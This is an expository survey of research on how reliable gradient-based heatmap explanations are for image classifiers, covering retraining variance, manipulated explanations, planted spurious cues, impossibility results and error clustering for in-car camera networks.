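When two versions of an image produce different heatmaps, an engineer can check whether the network's output depends on different regions by ablating, in both versions, the regions that each heatmap highlights. If each ablation affects the output in the same way in both versions, the difference between the heatmaps does not reflect a difference in what the output depends on.

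### Networks trained from different random starts

Training begins from random weights and presents the images in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023). The copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, they computed the average heatmap over the copies and the standard deviation of each pixel's score, then divided the overall size of the average by the overall size of the deviations. A ratio below 1 means the random part of the heatmap is larger than the part the networks share.

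Averaging over n networks should improve the ratio by a factor of √n, or about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. The last column applies this rule to find how many networks would bring the ratio up to 3:

| Method (ResNet-18) | Ratio for one network | Networks needed for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 61 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 22 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 20 |
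| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 19 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 2.36 | 2 |

SHAP, which did worst, averages what each part of the image adds to different combinations of other parts. Only Grad-CAM was clearly above 1. Some of its advantage must come from its coarseness, since a standard ResNet-18 ends in a 4 by 4 grid at the image size used here. A method can also be perfectly stable without explaining the network, for example by always highlighting the centre of the picture. Even for Grad-CAM, Woerl and colleagues found pairs of networks whose heatmaps could lead a reader to different conclusions.

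Giving every copy the same initial weights raised the ratio for plain gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the images also contributes to the variation. In tests on small pictures of clothes, wider networks had more consistent gradients, while added depth and ReLUs made them less consistent. The ratio was unrelated to how good the prediction was, so an engineer can't assume that the heatmap of a confident prediction will stay similar after retraining.

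Woerl and colleagues wanted to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. For that purpose, differences between networks are noise, which averaging removes. But when a particular network fails, some of those differences may explain why. Woerl and colleagues think the heatmaps vary partly because the networks rely on different features of the same class. If one copy in 30 mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the average heatmap mostly reflects the 29 copies that did not. It would be better to count first how many retrained copies make the same error. Averaging the heatmaps of the copies that do can show what they have in common, but only the deployed network's own heatmap can be evidence about that network.

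### Networks retrained to mislead

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the network instead of the images. They continued training ordinary ImageNet classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed the heatmaps towards a chosen form, such as a bright frame around the edge of every image. Another penalty lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally scored highest. On 10,000 images not seen in training, the bright-frame attack on Grad-CAM succeeded for 82% to 97%, depending on the network, and the attack on the highest-scoring pixels succeeded for 96% to nearly 100%. The researchers chose the thresholds for success themselves. Accuracy usually fell by about 2 percentage points, and by 3.1 at most.

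They also trained networks to swap the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. This worked well on VGG-19, partly on ResNet-50 and hardly at all on DenseNet-121.

The new heatmaps would be correct if the retraining had changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original heatmaps, the outputs of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated heatmaps had less effect than removing them at random. The manipulated network was still using much the same regions, so the retraining had changed its explanation but not the reasons for its decision. Weight-randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passes, do not protect against this kind of manipulation.

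*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why a network's gradients can be changed so much without changing its outputs on real images. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and training constrains the network only there. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, u and v, are equal in every real image. The functions u + v and 101u − 99v then give the same output on all of them, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (101, −99). The paper applies a theorem from geometry to show that derivatives in directions that point away from the real images can take any value. Contrastive scores do not solve this, because someone could add 100u − 100v, which is zero on every real image, to one logit and not to the others. The altered function's gradient still correctly describes how the output would change if the two pixels differed, but in this example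 no real image contains such a difference.

A company that audits a supplier's network by its heatmaps alone is therefore trusting the supplier. In the case Heo and colleagues tested, adding small random changes to the weights did not expose or undo the manipulation, but removing pixels did expose it.

### A shift that the first layer cancels

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* compares networks that compute the same thing from differently encoded pixels. If someone adds a fixed pattern m to every image, a network can cancel it exactly by changing the constant in each first-layer unit from b to b − w·m:

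w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

A unit with one pixel of value 0.25, a weight of 2 and no constant has a sum of 0.5. Shifting the pixel by −1 to −0.75 and setting the constant to 2 leaves the sum at 0.5. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 0.5 to −1.5.

The simplest such shift changes the encoding from black-is-zero to white-is-zero, and a black baseline protects Integrated Gradients against it. A patterned shift, chosen for the purpose, made a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient-times-input heatmap of a digit. A chequered shift also showed up in the heatmaps of a version of LRP and of Integrated Gradients, even with a uniform black baseline. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it estimates its reference from the variation in the data, which a constant shift does not change. SmoothGrad did not help because it only averages the scores of the underlying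 method.

These heatmaps change although neither the network's behaviour nor the picture has changed, so the fault lies entirely with the explanation. For Integrated Gradients, an easy fix is to shift the baseline in the same way as the image. The path between them then passes through the same pictures, and the scores are identical. An engineer should therefore apply the same preprocessing to the baseline as to the photographs, including any subtraction of an average training image, since that subtraction is a shift with a pattern.

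### Different methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the scores differed only in size.

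Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. If one method ranks wheels, frame, rider, road and another ranks frame, wheels, sky, kerb, their feature agreement for k = 4 is 0.5 and their rank agreement is 0. The researchers found that six popular methods often disagreed, across several kinds of data and model. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

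Some disagreement is harmless, because methods such as the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. They cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their argument goes a little too far for someone investigating a failure, because an ablation can test a claim such as "the network would not have predicted 'cyclist' without the wheels", whichever method suggested it.

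*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often, which would spare users some confusion. But agreement that comes from training is weak evidence that the explanations are right, since Heo and colleagues showed that networks can be trained to produce particular heatmaps without changing what they rely on.

### Shattered gradients

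Plain gradients are especially unstable in deep ReLU networks. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed that in an untrained network without skip connections, the gradients for two different inputs have a correlation of

1 / 2ᴸ

where L is the number of layers. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every unit is active. In each layer, they assume, half the units are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both. One path in 2ᴸ is then active for the first input, but only one in 4ᴸ for both, so the two inputs share just 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001, and the gradient looks like random noise as the input varies.

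Skip connections help a great deal, because they let signals bypass the ReLUs. In residual networks that also rescale each layer's activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

The proof covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. It also concerns inputs that share only a quarter of their active units, whereas two nearly identical photographs would share almost all of them. It therefore only partly explains the speckle in real heatmaps. Still, Smilkov and colleagues saw swings in a trained network's derivatives, which suggests that some shattering remains after training.

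### Averaging, filtering and smoother activations

SmoothGrad averages the swings out by adding noise to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar result by replacing each ReLU, for the explanation only, with the softplus function

(1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

which rounds off the kink. A smaller β makes the curve gentler, and their limit on how far the gradient can turn shrinks in proportion to β. Lowering β to about 1 restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images. For a single unit, they proved that softplus gives the same result as averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise, which closely resembles SmoothGrad's. Softplus needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy. Both were much harder to attack than the unsmoothed methods. Averaging also helped against manipulated networks: to mislead SmoothGrad, Heo and colleagues had to sacrifice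 about 10% of VGG-19's top-five accuracy.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the speckle to max-pooling. On the backward pass, a max-pooling layer sends the whole signal to the largest value in each neighbourhood and nothing to the others, which leaves a chequered pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. Their method, FORGrad, removes the fine detail from the gradient with a filter and keeps the broader patches. On ResNet-50, it had these effects:

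| Method | Insertion minus deletion score, before → after | Change in heatmap under random noise, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.76 |

The insertion and deletion results are weaker evidence than they look, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the filter's cut-off for each method and network to maximise that same score, though on other images. Insertion also tends to favour compact patches over scattered pixels, regardless of which pixels the network relied on. Filtering made almost no difference on a third measure, which correlates attribution scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. The cut-off was not tuned for stability under noise, so the improvement there is better evidence, but it is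 small for SmoothGrad and absent for Integrated Gradients.

### A heatmap of a smoother stand-in

Muzellec and colleagues call the fine detail an artefact, partly because a filtered gradient predicted small changes in the output almost as well as the full gradient. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite. In their view, a grainy heatmap reflects real, sharp transitions in the network, and a smoothed heatmap describes a different function from the deployed network.

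In the max(u, v) network, replacing the ReLU with softplus (β = 1) gives scores of 0.502 and 0.498 at (1.00, 0.99), and swapping the pixels barely changes them. These scores are sensible, since either pixel alone would nearly suffice. But the smoothed network outputs 1.69, while the original outputs 1.00.

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the real network and its stand-in, added up over the data. The stand-in is usually only implicit in the method, so they estimate the gap from how much the method changes the average fineness of detail in the heatmap. The values below are on an arbitrary scale, and only those within a column are comparable:

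| Method | Small ReLU network | Same design, trained with softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

A large gap suggests that a method has discarded detail, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that the method is faithful, because two heatmaps can be equally grainy and highlight different objects. Guided Backprop, for example, has a gap of zero in two columns, although it gives nearly the same heatmap for every class. Grad-CAM's large gap on ResNet-50 is partly due to its coarse grid, which is a known limitation.

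The second column suggests that training with a smooth activation avoids the trade-off. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the small network with softplus from the beginning, the fineness of its plain gradient fell by almost half, from 0.390 to 0.202, and there was no gap because the smooth function was the network itself. However, networks with smoother activations took longer to train. Retraining also doesn't help explain an error that a ReLU network has already made, since the retrained network is a different one and may not make that error.

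For a network already in use, smoothing is reasonable as long as the engineer reads the result as an average over similar images. It fails when the error depends on a sharp transition, for example when slight compression noise makes the network label a pedestrian "lamp post". Smoothing would then remove the transition that needs explaining. The engineer can check for this by looking at how the network classifies each of SmoothGrad's noisy copies. If 45 of 50 copies still get the same wrong label, the averaged heatmap is about the error. If only five do, it mostly describes images that the network got right or got wrong in some other way.

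## Diagnosing defects planted in image classifiers

An experimenter who plants a defect in a classifier knows what is wrong with it, so they can check whether heatmaps reveal the fault. This test resembles an engineer's task more closely than ablation or randomisation tests do, because the engineer wants to know what to repair.

### Four planted defects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods, 13 of them backward methods, on four kinds of defect: a spurious background, wrong training labels, damaged weights, and test images unlike the training set.

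For the first defect, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown skies and bamboo with no animal, the network still gave the matching label 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background. They reasoned that the ideal heatmap would be bright on the background and dark on the animal. The structural similarity (SSIM) between this ideal and the actual heatmaps was 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.08 for VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad. They also tried a second ideal, weighted by the method's own heatmap of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against it, and VarGrad scored 0.98, but this comparison is generous because it partly compares each method with itself.

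Heatmaps did not help identify wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared heatmaps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with its correct label and the other with the wrong label. The two heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. This is unsurprising because the mistake is in the label and a heatmap can only highlight pixels. Ranking the training images by how strongly each one influenced the network's loss on itself worked better in a small trial. An engineer checking images in that order would have had to look through 11% of the training set on average.

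Damaging the weights amounted to a weight-randomisation test, which Guided Backprop and its relatives failed again. To test unfamiliar images, the researchers gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on clothes. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.57 to 0.70, although the rank correlation between the pixels' scores was almost exactly zero. A person can therefore find the heatmaps much alike even though only one of the networks was trained on clothes.

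### A cue the network has to use

The background test is flawed because a heatmap that highlights the animal as well as the background may be correct. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on the birds and dogs could classify accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

Their own design makes the original picture useless for the task. They took photographs of two bird species, replaced each label by the toss of a coin, and then altered every image that had received one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. Only the alteration now predicts the label. More generally, if each label survives with probability r and is otherwise flipped, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

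max(r, 1 − r)

If a coin toss decides each image's label, a network that ignores the alteration is limited to 50% accuracy, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it. That network's heatmap should put nearly all of its score in the altered region. The same region counts in the unaltered images too, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, each on a random pair of similar species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. On the 70 models that exceeded 95% accuracy, none of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put close to 100% of its score in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would have scored 40%.

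For the watermark, a high attribution score for pixels outside the region is hard to justify. The brightness and hue tests are less clear-cut, because a network may detect whether a region is too bright by comparing it with its surroundings. Pixels outside the region would then affect the output, although they carry no information about the label by themselves.

### Known and unknown cues

In both designs, the experimenter knows where to look, but an engineer who inherits a faulty network usually does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for grading knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

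They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added one of three spurious features to the training images of a single class: a small tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the feature, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the feature. They classed a network as faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three features.

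They then put the tag on test images and measured how closely each heatmap resembled one with all its score on the tag:

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

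The faulty networks' heatmaps highlight the tag, but so do those of networks that do not use it. In the dog photographs, the two kinds of network are almost impossible to tell apart by their heatmaps. Part of the measured similarity may come from SSIM, which also scores two maps as more alike when they are dark in the same places. Even so, a bright tag in a heatmap is not enough to conclude that the network uses it. Pasting the tag onto other images, as the researchers did to sort their networks, is a much better test and needs no heatmap.

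The methods did worse on the blurred background. Even for faulty networks, similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. A blur has no outline of its own, and a reader who saw the background highlighted in the map might not guess that its sharpness was the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who doesn't suspect it. If the maps were alike, they would give the engineer no reason to suspect a fault. Guided Backprop's maps were fairly alike, with a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75, but the other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. These low scores seem to conflict with their conclusion that the methods cannot reveal an unknown tag. The conclusion may still be right, because retraining alone changes heatmaps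 a good deal, and an engineer with one faulty network has no normal one to compare it with.

Other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. In TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and measures how sensitive a class's logit is to the direction in a hidden layer that separates those examples from other images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for ordinary anatomical concepts did not reveal the defects. Another method, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

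*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualisations of abnormally trained networks differed from those of normal ones. It covered a wider range of faults, including planted backdoors, which make a network misbehave when an image contains a trigger. The methods detected starkly abnormal networks but struggled with subtler faults, and they often failed to identify the images that set off the abnormal behaviour, such as those containing a spurious feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective at detecting unknown spurious features.

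### What users made of the heatmaps

Similarity scores do not show whether a person would notice the fault. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling it. The average ratings for two of the networks were:

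| Heatmap shown | Normal network | Network relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The researchers stress that participants did not reject the faulty network convincingly, and some recommended it. But with two of the three methods, participants rated it at least 1.5 points lower than the normal network. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it no worse. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training set, so the faulty network's predictions were probably right and the heatmaps were the main clue to the defect.

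For the other defects, participants gave low ratings mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. This cue would not help someone who can't judge the predictions, such as an engineer looking at X-rays.

The 2022 study added a control group that saw no explanations, and warned only some of its 200 participants about possible spurious features. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warned | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warned |
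|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the faulty network's median rating by one point compared with no explanation, but only to the middle of the scale. Warning participants made no further difference. Only warned participants using TCAV rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion about a visible feature if the user looks at images containing it and generates heatmaps for the class associated with it. This conclusion seems slightly overstated, because their own tests produced false alarms.

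### The photographer's tag

The best-known success in this field involved a defect that nobody had planted. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, and researchers had used it for almost a decade without noticing that about a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag near the bottom edge. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe how LRP heatmaps exposed a classifier that relied on this tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

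The classifier was an older, non-neural design called a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small local patterns in eight areas of the image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. LRP can be extended to such models. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% on horses and a neural network scored 81.6%, so the scores did not reveal a problem. But the neural network's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner.

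Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits, more than the heatmaps, established that the tag caused the classifier's "horse" predictions. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction.

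People had first spotted the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. To search a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Link similar heatmaps to form a graph, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside and few between them.
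4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues of the graph, which suggests how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Have a person inspect the groups, with a two-dimensional plot if that helps.

An extreme case illustrates the fourth step. Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with every pair inside a group linked and no links between the groups. The eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. In real data the groups are weakly linked, so the first few eigenvalues are small but not all zero.

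For the horse pictures, the analysis found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. It used the tag in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

The method also revealed that the neural network had learned to treat plain blue padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded photographs by repeating their border pixels, which usually produced a plain blue strip around aeroplanes. Nobody had noticed the network's use of this strip when inspecting heatmaps by hand for all 20 categories. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which again confirmed the finding. This confirmation mattered because the heatmaps came from the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, one of the rules that Sixt and colleagues later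 found to be class-insensitive.

The tag was easy to find by clustering heatmaps. It was small, so it produced a compact bright spot, and it was in nearly the same place each time, so the shrunken heatmaps matched. It appeared in enough horse pictures to form a group, but not in all of them, so the group stood out from the others. The padding was larger but just as regular in position. A blurred background would not produce a compact spot, and a feature that moved around the picture would scatter its heatmaps over many groups. Clustering does not require anyone to suspect the feature in advance, though a person still has to recognise that a group is odd.

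### What a score implies about a change

After seeing a heatmap, an engineer usually wants to know how the output would change if a feature were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot determine this in general. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but not plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME.

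The baseline must also differ from the image by more than the change in question, as a black image normally does. The model family must include simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do.

Three functions of one input x show how the proof works. Take a baseline of 0 and an image with x = 1:

| Function | Formula up to x = 0.8 | Formula from x = 0.8 | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
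|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 − 0.25x | x | 0 | Output rises |

With one input, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small increase in the input. A and C behave identically near the image, but C's score is 0. The scores correctly give the total change in output from the baseline to the image, but they don't show how the function behaves near the image, because it can curve between the two.

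Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours near the image, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the probability of reporting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present, both for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

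A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing. The same is true of tests for whether the output depends on a feature at all, which is what an engineer asks about a suspected tag. The proof also covers groups of features.

This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might behave better than the ones in the proof, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons for concern. First, they show that for a family of very simple random functions, axⁿ − x, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the scores how the output would respond to changes in single features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in nearly every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on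 images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole tag or bicycle.

They recommend defining the question and querying the model directly. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence on ten suspect pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. An engineer who wants to test one specific change, such as deleting the tag, needs only two evaluations per image.

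*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds with an impossibility result that it calls bleaker because it applies to extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Its remedy is to score groups of features together, and it criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. This criticism is not quite fair, given their result on direct queries. *Sum-of-Parts* also builds the grouping into a new network, so the method doesn't explain the errors of a network already in use.

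### Tracing an error to training pixels

Ablating a feature requires that it be in the image, and the red square in Bacha and George's sheep-and-cow experiment was not. Their method, training feature attribution, found it in the training images instead. The method first compares a training image with the misread test image by

S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. S is positive when a training step on the one image would also reduce the loss on the other, and negative when it would increase it. The score of each training pixel is then the derivative of S with respect to that pixel. Bacha and George average these scores over noisy copies of the training image, as in SmoothGrad.

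Researchers checked the scores by keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels, replacing the rest with the dataset's average, and training a small CIFAR-10 network on the result for one step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. The advantage remained statistically significant until they kept 70% of the pixels. This is direct evidence that the scores identify pixels that matter in a single training step, but it doesn't show whether they matter over the whole training run that produced the error.

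In another experiment, they varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, the network more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highest training-pixel scores fell on the patch. Unlike the red square, this patch was also in the test images, so an ordinary heatmap might have revealed it too.

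The method needs the training set, which a company that buys a network may not have. An engineer also has to decide whether a highlighted region is a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

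## Grouping the errors of in-vehicle camera networks

A company that tests an in-car camera network may have thousands of errors to explain. One network that classifies where a driver is looking got 5,371 of 132,630 test images wrong. It is impractical to study that many heatmaps one at a time, and many of the errors probably have the same cause.

### What the safety standards ask for

Two road vehicle standards apply here, ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctions and ISO 21448 for hazards that can arise without a malfunction. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes both as requiring manufacturers to identify the situations in which a system might give unsafe outputs, then design countermeasures, such as adding a different type of sensor.

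One such situation is a driver's head turned so far that one eye is barely visible. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, what harm it could do, and whether more training images or a second camera would help, but they can't work this out from the heatmap of one face.

According to *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448, allows accuracy targets but does not treat them as sufficient. Engineers remain liable for hazardous situations that are rare in the test set. For example, a simulator that spreads head angles evenly between 160 and 220 degrees produces few faces at either extreme, so a network could fail on most of those faces and still have high average accuracy.

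The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) links the standard to operational design domains, which describe in terms people can understand where a system is meant to work.

### How HUDD groups errors

Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. They reasoned that errors with the same cause should involve the same neurons, and so have similar relevance scores. HUDD compares scores inside the network, where they expected the background to matter less than in the pixel heatmaps whose clustering exposed the horse-picture tag.

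1. Run LRP on every failing test image and record the relevance of every neuron in each layer. One convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 169 positions and 256 channels, which gives 43,264 scores per image.
2. Rescale each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1 over all the failing images. Then compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of images, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores.
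3. Start with each image as its own cluster, and keep merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. Stop at the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
4. Do this for every layer and keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. Have an engineer look at about five images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.
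6. Collect new unlabelled images, select those whose relevance scores are closest to the failing images, and label only those. Duplicate images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, then retrain the network on the original training set plus these images.

The comparison between layers in step 4 is not quite fair. The distance adds up differences over all neurons, so distances in a layer with 43,264 scores will be 3.25 times those in a layer with 4,096 if neurons differ by similar amounts in both. HUDD also divides its measure of tightness by the number of clusters, which favours layers that split into many clusters. It may therefore not select the layer whose clusters best match the causes of error.

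### Results on six networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on four driver-monitoring networks that used simulated images and two networks that used real photographs. They compared HUDD with two baselines that labelled the same number of new images but chose them at random. One baseline retrained the network on all of these images, and the other only on the ones the network got wrong.

| Network's task | Failing images | Clusters | Share of failing images inspected | Accuracy before | Accuracy after HUDD | Accuracy after better baseline |
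|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 13.82% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

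The landmark network has more clusters because it outputs the positions of 27 points on the face instead of a class. For each failing image, the backward pass started from the point with the largest error. Fahmy and colleagues then clustered the errors separately for seven parts of the face.

Accuracy rose by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but most of the larger gains came from having more training images. HUDD beat the better baseline by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. Even that advantage may be overstated, because HUDD chose new images for their resemblance to the test errors, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set.

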